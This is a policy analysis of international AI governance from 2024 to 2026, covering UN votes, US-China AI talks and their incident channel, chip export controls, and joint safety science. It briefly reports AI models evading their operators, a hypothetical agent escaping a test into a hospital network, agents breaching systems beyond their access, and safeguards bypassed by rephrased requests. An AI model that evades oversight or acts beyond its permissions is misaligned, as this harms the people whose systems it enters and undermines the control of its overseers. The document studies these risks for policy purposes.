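China co-sponsored the American resolution in March 2024, according to *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The Chinese resolution followed on 1 July. Its sponsors asked richer countries to help developing ones gain access to AI, and the Assembly also adopted it by consensus, meaning no member insisted on a vote.

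Both resolutions covered only civilian uses and warned of AI's dangers while praising its benefits, as Qatar Tribune's *United Nations adopts China proposed resolution on closing gap in AI access* reported. The American drafters put more emphasis on safety and the Chinese drafters on access. The Associated Press saw the two resolutions as a sign that the rivals were cooperating on the first international steps.

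That was a fair reading at the time, but the next resolution showed how little a government's silence can mean.

### The Scientific Panel and the vote on its members

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess existing research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, according to the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No group of states sponsored the draft, so we can't use a list of sponsors to tell which states supported it most strongly.

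Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its priorities, above all capacity-building. The European Union welcomed the consensus. The United States did not demand a vote on the AI resolution. At the same meeting, the United Nations reported, it did demand one on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text.

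Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN press release on the meeting. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The two bodies' terms had not changed since August, so the American silence then evidently did not mean support.

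Only Paraguay voted with the United States. The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement also made on behalf of Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, among others, so most of America's close allies had publicly disagreed with it. The British delegate also welcomed the panel, but asked its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

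The two abstentions came from Tunisia and Ukraine. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who, according to Ukraine's delegate, managed a leading Russian state-owned bank. Its abstention did not reflect doubt about AI governance.

Only 121 members recorded a vote or an abstention, and the other 72 recorded neither. Some of their delegates may have been absent, and others may have preferred not to oppose the United States publicly. The 117 votes for the panel therefore show wide support, but they don't show what more than a third of the membership thought.

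### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers, and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and research, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The 163 countries amount to 84% of the UN's members, a far larger share than took part in the vote on the panel.

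El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session and then published a summary, which CADE describes as a record of the main discussions and of "emerging areas of convergence". The recurring themes were closing the global divide in AI, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders and with groups outside government. According to the summary, developing countries want to be able to build, shape and govern AI systems as well as use them, and participants called for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions to make that possible.

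The recurring themes that CADE lists do not include a limit on frontier models, a common threshold for dangerous capabilities, or a way to check what developers do. This is not very surprising, because the consultations before the session had already shown that governments put capacity-building first, and a technical limit is hard to negotiate in an open meeting of 3,000 people. "Convergence" also means less in a chairs' summary than in a negotiated text. It means that the chairs heard many speakers make similar points, and no government has to accept their account.

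The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and more will depend on it than on the first. Resolution 79/325 requires its co-chairs to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". The results will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the broad agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls this provision the most significant change from the previous draft of the resolution. It gives governments something to negotiate, and so a reason to try to influence the wording early. That became one of the main complaints in November.

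### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council is the UN body that can issue decisions binding on every member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto them. On 23 September 2026 the Council heard scientists and company heads describe models that had evaded their operators and an attack that involved an autonomous AI agent.

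The two leading AI powers responded in opposite ways. The American representative rejected global governance of AI and what he described as shifting responsibility onto international organisations, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China called for restrictions and close cooperation in the interest of safety. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, said that certain major powers were using the opposing position to try to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". He named no country, but CNews took him to mean the United States. President Trump had told the UN that America was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

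China's call for restrictions is harder to assess than the American refusal. The United States had already voted against a UN body on AI, so its speech was consistent with its record. China has not had to vote on a restriction that would apply to its own developers, and at the UN it has pressed more consistently for capacity-building than for limits. China may well be sincere, but a government that trails in a technology has an interest in restraining the leader. It also gains from appearing more responsible when it knows the leader will refuse.

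Because each side has a veto, the Council cannot realistically make a binding decision on frontier AI at present. It can still hear evidence. In November, according to EconoTimes, Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software weakness into a working attack.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

The Russian draft, on "support for the functioning" of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, has a title that suggests routine administration. The Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved it on 24 November. Russia said it wanted governments to take stock of the two bodies' first year and confirm their support, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), which relays the Russian mission's account.

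The draft's 13 points also affirm a central coordinating role for the UN in the global discussion of AI. They call for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and commit to human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, highlights wider access for developing nations, the explicit exclusion of military uses, and opposition to the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations.

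According to the Russian mission, opponents complained during the talks that Russia was creating a parallel negotiating process, that the draft quoted selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and that it paid too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that his side had removed the most problematic provisions, but the changes did not win over the critics.

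#### Why the United States and the European Union both objected

The two gave different reasons for opposing the draft. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others, EconoTimes reported. Given the earlier complaint about open source, this probably refers to the draft's preference for models that anyone can download and adapt. Such a preference would suit developing countries that want cheap access but be less welcome to American companies that sell access to closed models.

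Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected to the procedure. It said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. That process is most likely the review of the Global Digital Compact. Members had agreed that the co-chairs of the second Dialogue would prepare their common understandings for that review. If the Assembly first adopted a Russian list of priorities, Russia could cite it in New York as settled language.

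The European Union welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue, so it could presumably support a future text on the same subject that came through the agreed procedure. The United States objects to the two bodies themselves, so a new draft with neutral wording on technology would address the reason it gave in November but not the objection it made in February.

Chumakov called these reasons pretexts. He said Western states wanted to delay decisions, and that some did not want to commit to helping developing countries or to expressing concern about the concentration of AI in a few hands. He may be partly right, since a procedural objection lets a state oppose a text without arguing against aid. But the European objection is at least consistent with what European governments had done before. They accepted capacity-building as a purpose of the Dialogue in 2025, and an Estonian diplomat helped write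 the summary that put it at the centre.

#### How strong the result was

The Russian draft passed with 79 votes, from only 41% of the UN's members. On the same day, the committee approved a text on trade and development, also a priority of developing countries, by 134 votes to 3. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so even if every vote for the Russian draft came from the group, dozens of its members must have abstained, stayed away or voted against it.

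Some governments had reservations about the draft. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue, a concern close to the European complaint. Zambia abstained over funding for poor countries to attend the second Dialogue. Paraguay voted against, as it had in February.

It is unclear whether 42 or 47 states abstained. EconoTimes reports 47, but it gives the same figure for the trade vote, so one of the two may be a copying error. However, 47 abstentions would mean that 183 states took part, which fits the committee's other votes that day better than 178 does. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because the UN does not count abstentions when working out a majority. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December 2026.

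### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China argues for a strong UN role but has also been founding an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government offered to host the headquarters in the city. Chinese officials said the organisation would aim to promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries that lag behind in AI, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards more closely. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later.

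The organisation is meant to be a permanent intergovernmental body, which makes it more substantial than a summit or a declaration. None of its three aims involves inspecting developers or limiting what they build. The third could still matter for safety, because countries that adopt common technical standards also adopt whatever testing those standards require.

The new organisation would be independent of the UN. Its members are founding it by an agreement among themselves, so the General Assembly would not appoint its staff, set its budget or direct its work. China says that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and presents the organisation as a complement. The two could divide the work, with the UN hosting discussion among all countries and the Shanghai organisation providing training, equipment and shared models. They could also compete, particularly over standards,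 since a developing country that received its computing power through the Shanghai organisation would have a reason to prefer the rules written there.

So far the organisation is much smaller than the coalition that votes with China at the UN. At least 50 of the 79 governments that backed the Russian draft, which China supported, had not signed in Shanghai four months earlier. Some may still be considering joining, but voting for a resolution is easier than joining an organisation that may later ask for contributions and loyalty.

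### Concern about risk, the wish for access, and alignment

A government may vote for an AI resolution because it fears what AI could do, wants a share of the technology, or is siding with the sponsor against the sponsor's rivals. Some of these motives are easier to distinguish in the UN's record than others.

#### Concern about risk

The votes on civilian AI show almost nothing about how concerned members are about its dangers. The two resolutions of 2024 mentioned dangers but passed without a vote, the vote of February 2026 was on a list of names, and the Russian draft is mainly about development. Members have never had to vote on a standalone safety measure for frontier models.

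The nearest substitutes are votes on military AI, which a different committee handles. In November 2024 that committee voted 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution that warned of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to adopt a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

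These are large majorities for statements of concern, but the 2024 draft only encouraged governments to act and asked the Secretary-General for a report. And a government that worries about AI in weapons may give little thought to loss of control over a commercial model, or may see it as a problem for the United States and China.

#### Alignment with a bloc

The military votes are a better test of alignment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States supported the 2024 text but voted against a similar one in 2025, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said that the text risked leading towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". A year later, the United States and Russia took opposite sides on the Russian draft. A shared reluctance to accept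 outside limits on their own military programmes therefore explains their joint vote in 2025 better than loyalty to a bloc does.

Russia and North Korea had also voted against the 2024 text on military AI, and Belarus and Nicaragua had abstained. These are four of the five sponsors of the Russian draft of November 2026, so they probably excluded military uses from it deliberately. The draft is not evidence that its sponsors want more international control of AI in general.

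India and Qatar voted for the Russian draft, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). Nine days earlier, both had signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. They evidently saw no conflict between seeking American chips and seeking a larger say at the UN.

Geopolitical alignment seems to explain part of the opposition. In the same month, another UN committee approved Russia's annual resolution against the glorification of Nazism, which Western states have long regarded as a vehicle for Russian propaganda about Ukraine. The Russian site Life.ru, in *Российский доклад по Украине привлёк внимание ЕС при обсуждении резолюции ООН* (2026), gives the result as 117 to 53, with 9 abstentions. If most of those 53 states also voted against the AI draft, many of the 57 that opposed it would probably have opposed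 almost any Russian text. The comparison is rough because the totals don't show whether the same states voted against both.

The votes in favour differ much more, at 117 and 79. Dozens of governments that supported Russia on one text apparently wouldn't do so on AI, so Russian sponsorship alone can't explain the weak result. Concerns about mandates and money, like those Mexico and Zambia raised, may also have reduced support for the draft.

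#### The wish for access

Developing countries have asked for access and capacity-building in nearly every debate. Iraq did so for the Group of 77 in August 2025, and Uruguay asked for fair inclusion on the group's behalf in February 2026. Iran and Cuba made similar points for themselves. Governments repeated the request under different sponsors and in different kinds of debate, which is good evidence that the wish for access is real and widely held.

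The counts of supporting states are weaker evidence. The Chinese resolution of 2024 and the Russian draft both promised wider access, but 140 states supported the first and 79 the second. The difference can't safely be attributed to Russia's sponsorship, because the Chinese resolution passed without a vote, and it is easier to support such a text than a contested one. The Russian draft also contained the disputed wording on monopolies and came with the quarrel over procedure.

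A cleaner test would be a vote on a request for access, with a neutral sponsor and no dispute about the process. Resolution 79/325 came close, since the President of the General Assembly submitted it and closing digital divides was one of its stated aims. But nobody asked for a vote, so there is no count to compare.

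## The United States and China: what the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States on 23 September 2026, the same day the American representative at the Security Council rejected global governance of AI. By the time Xi left, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The Trump administration evidently objects much less to dealing with China directly than to dealing with it through the UN.

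The two governments had tried this once before, under President Biden. That attempt produced one meeting and one sentence.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with White House and State Department staff leading the American side and the Foreign Ministry leading the Chinese one. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint text. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, which by then included export controls on advanced chips. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

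Biden and Xi got a little further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made the same promise about its own weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 one of its officials publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Agreeing was therefore a real step for China, though one that required it to give up little, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The leaders did not define human control or agree on how to verify it, and they made no similar promise about conventional weapons.

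### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. The AI talks later in the year took place within this programme of visits and trade negotiations.

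The first round came just before the Washington summit. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry presumably meant the first under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

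Diplomats and security staff ran the Geneva talks. Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, are much more senior than those delegates and can probably settle more in one meeting. But they could also trade a concession on AI safety for one on farm goods, and neither runs a body that tests AI models.

The two governments published separate lists of what their leaders agreed to in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

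| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
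| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

The accounts match on every practical point, which is good evidence that officials settled the wording together. They differ on what to call AI. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. A Chinese spokesperson, quoted by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but did not say that China would use it. The name matters little, but the White House claimed an agreement that the Chinese government did not confirm, and the same problem came up in November over something more important.

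The leaders also described the talks very differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop America's progress because it was so far ahead, Al Bayan reported. His two accounts of China's position conflict, unless he thought Xi had changed his mind within the week. Xi called for AI to stay under human control. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. He was presumably referring to American chip controls.

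### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, as Global Times relayed it, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Two days after the meeting, the White House had not published its own account.

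Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed at the meeting to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved.

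The first of these promises would bar a drone from choosing between two targets, while the last would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation. Most armed forces could keep the last promise without changing anything, but the first would rule out weapons that several countries are developing.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin that day and could have included it in the joint declaration they issued with him. The declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The Greek site Newsbomb published the full text and noted that it does not mention AI. The omission is weak evidence against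 Bessent's account, because the wording also needed the agreement of Russia, which voted against both recent UN texts on military AI.

Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's report but doesn't confirm it, because Xi says much the same about all kinds of AI. The 2024 sentence is narrower, but both governments published it, so either can hold the other to it. If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the idea of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general, but so far he is the only source for this.

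A written version would still need to define "involved," because an officer who approves fifty recommended strikes in a minute is involved but can hardly be said to control them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He worried that commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make.

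### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have promised. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and gets into the network of a Chinese hospital, whose staff see an intrusion from American servers. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that in a case like this it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway. The channel's main purpose is to let them give that assurance quickly.

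The American government has to know about the escape before it can warn anyone. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. California has such a rule, but companies there report to the state rather than the federal government.

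Officials then need a definition of an incident to decide whether this one qualifies. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's definition but perhaps not Chan's.

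A low threshold for warnings seems better for preventing misunderstandings, because the victims will notice the intrusion long before anyone knows how much harm it has done. The drawback is that officials will get many minor warnings and learn to ignore them.

The governments have not published a definition of what should prompt an official to call the other side. Before the Washington summit, Bessent said that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48, but a list of topics does not establish when to call. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

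The channel also needs named contacts. Whoever answers in Beijing must understand what an AI agent is, be available at any hour, and be able to reach the people defending the hospital. Triolo thought dedicated technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or from new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that a warning should go quickly to the two countries' leaders if the incident affected the systems that command nuclear weapons. Arab 48 noted that the White House text does not name the agencies that will run the channel.

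Warnings should also have a time limit. Bessent has come closest to giving one. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases him as saying in a November speech that either side should be able to warn the other "promptly". That could mean an hour or a week. Attackers now exploit new software weaknesses so quickly that a warning that arrived a week later would often be useless.

Protecting the information is probably the hardest part. To be useful, the American warning would have to explain how the agent got in, which might reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software and something about what the company's newest model can do. China could use the flaw in its own cyber operations, or publish the warning to embarrass the company. Officials who expect this will send vague warnings or none. Triolo said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect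 sensitive information. They have published no rules for doing so.

Finally, the side that receives a warning must be obliged to answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on an existing line that neither side was obliged to answer. The September 2026 texts do not oblige either government to answer warnings about AI incidents. According to Xinhua, the two countries' armed forces did agree that month to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such a memorandum might help if an AI incident looked like a military attack.

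As of mid-November, the governments had made none of these five elements public. They may have settled some privately, and they have good reasons to keep the names of contacts and the handling of secrets confidential. They have much less reason to withhold the definition, because companies need to know what to report. Bessent said in November that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was apparently not yet working about six weeks after the summit.

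United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control. If the round went ahead as planned, it was the first chance to fill in these details.

### The chip rule of November 2026

American controls on the sale of AI chips to China began before any of these talks. The newest control and the latest summit came in the same week in November 2026.

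On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department published an interim rule to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips from renting time on them in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though companies with American headquarters are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

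China's Commerce Ministry said on the Tuesday that it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China has the means to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

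The meeting went ahead despite the quarrel. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither that account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments seem to have chosen to keep chips separate from AI cooperation that week.

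Bessent works both on restricting China's access to chips and on asking China to share warnings. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent doesn't seem to see a contradiction between the two roles. He told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. On this view, export controls are a safety measure. Chinese officials are unlikely to agree, since the same controls would be just as useful to a government that cared only about winning.

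#### Do the controls obstruct the talks?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that safety talks can proceed while chip controls are in place. China agreed to the dialogue and the channel in September, when controls were already in force, and it kept to its plans for November after Washington tightened the controls.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Two weeks is a short time to look for retaliation, especially when both leaders wanted a successful summit and a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. China has also cut off similar talks before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could likewise suspend the AI dialogue over an unrelated dispute.

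The talks' influence on the controls is a little easier to see than the reverse. Head Topics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips, and quotes him telling reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". If that was his reason, the timing of the summit softened export policy somewhat. Trump also suggested that week that Nvidia, the American chip designer, might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer designs have overtaken them. For now, the most powerful Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the older H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own.

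The controls probably limit what the two governments will discuss more than they delay the talks. Each government is trying to deny the other an advantage, so neither will readily explain how it tests its best models, because good tests reveal what a model can do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. The two governments could still warn each other about a runaway agent, since the sender would reveal little and gain some protection from being blamed for an attack. It would be harder for them to share the details of a test, and harder still to let each other inspect data centres.

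### Dialogues between scientists

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on much more than their governments have. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio and the British-American computer scientist Stuart Russell have taken part, as has Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist.

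At their first meeting, in England in October 2023, they called on governments to require registration of the most powerful models. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy itself, improve itself or take steps to gain power without explicit human approval. No system should help people design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should it carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers and regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

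In Venice that September, they said countries should have authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, developers should show that their models would not cross red lines, and funders should pay for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again asked for red lines that others could verify.

Chinese and Western scientists signed these specific proposals together, which shows that experts on the two sides see the same dangers. But the scientists had nothing to give up by signing, since none of them could commit a government or, in most cases, a company.

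There are some signs that officials listened to the scientists. Xue Lan, who chairs an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, signed the Beijing statement, so at least one official adviser knew its contents. Two months later, ministers in Seoul named two severe risks, both close to limits proposed in the Beijing statement. However, China did not sign the ministers' text, and the ideas were already circulating among Western officials. The incident channel of 2026 resembles part of what the scientists had proposed in Venice, but two governments worried about accidents could easily have thought of it themselves, and neither government credited the scientists in the AI passages of its September account.

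Companies have held private talks too. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of American and Chinese officials. Meetings like these let a government learn what the other side might accept without proposing it. Because the talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether anything said there reached the officials who negotiated in 2024 or 2026.

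### First step or empty promise?

The case for the talks as a first step is that rivals have to start with something easy. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such discussions, because he doesn't think he has anything to lose from them.

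The written texts, however, require very little. The two governments promised one more exchange and a channel whose purpose they described in a single sentence. They accepted no limits on any civilian or military model and no duty to share any particular information. McGuire said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, although he thought dialogue could still build some confidence. Chan, despite his interest in the talks, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

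Almost nobody who calls the talks a first step claims that they bind anyone, and most critics don't object to them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether small agreements between the two countries tend to lead to larger ones. The record since 2023 offers only modest evidence that they do. After the Geneva talks, more than two years passed without anything like a second round. The Lima sentence may have helped lead to the military promise that Bessent described, but only if that promise exists as he described it.

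The 2026 talks have some advantages over the first attempt. The officials leading them are more senior, they had a date for another round within about two months, and the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia have given both governments a concrete problem to discuss. An incident channel is also useful without any further agreement, as long as someone answers it.

Like the first attempt, they are vulnerable because they depend on the two presidents. No treaty or law obliges either country to continue. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, said Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. He has about two years left in office, and the last set of AI talks did not continue after a change of president.

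## Joint science and joint testing of AI models

The scientists who met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai spoke only for themselves, but governments have commissioned scientific work on AI together. They back two international reports on the scientific evidence about AI, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of institutes that has tested models jointly. Chinese experts contribute to both reports, but China does not belong to the network. The American government belongs to the network but has kept its distance from both reports.

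### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

A team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research groups, writes the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2026 edition that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of the panel. The writers consider everyone's comments but decide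 for themselves what to change.

A government therefore backs the report mainly by nominating someone to comment on a draft. It doesn't approve the wording, and the report carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later.

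China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior scientists. Their participation is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can work on the same text, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government accepts what it says about loss of control.

### What the 2026 edition concludes

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable general-purpose models. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

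The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks and for harm from AI-generated media. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from this ability. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but so far few people seem to be using it for large-scale manipulation.

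Models can also give expert-level laboratory instructions and information about pathogens. It is unclear how much the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop someone with that help.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as an AI system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judge that current systems lack the capabilities to cause this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

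They find no effect of AI on overall employment so far, though demand for early-career workers has fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They favour several layers of protection because each one sometimes fails.

The International AI Safety Report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

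### The American decision not to endorse it

The US Department of Commerce backed the 2025 edition, but the United States is not on the 2026 list of backers. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The department did not respond to a request for comment, so its reasons are unknown.

A general retreat from international commitments may not explain the US position on the safety report. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, but it signed the New Delhi declaration on AI later in February, and the report required even less of it than the declaration did. The administration may have disliked that the report dealt only with risks, although nobody has published evidence of this.

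The US government's refusal to endorse the report had little effect on its contents. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped write it or advised on it, and the leading American developers reviewed it. The harm is mostly diplomatic, because American officials who want to dispute the findings can now point out that their government never endorsed them.

### The UN's Scientific Panel

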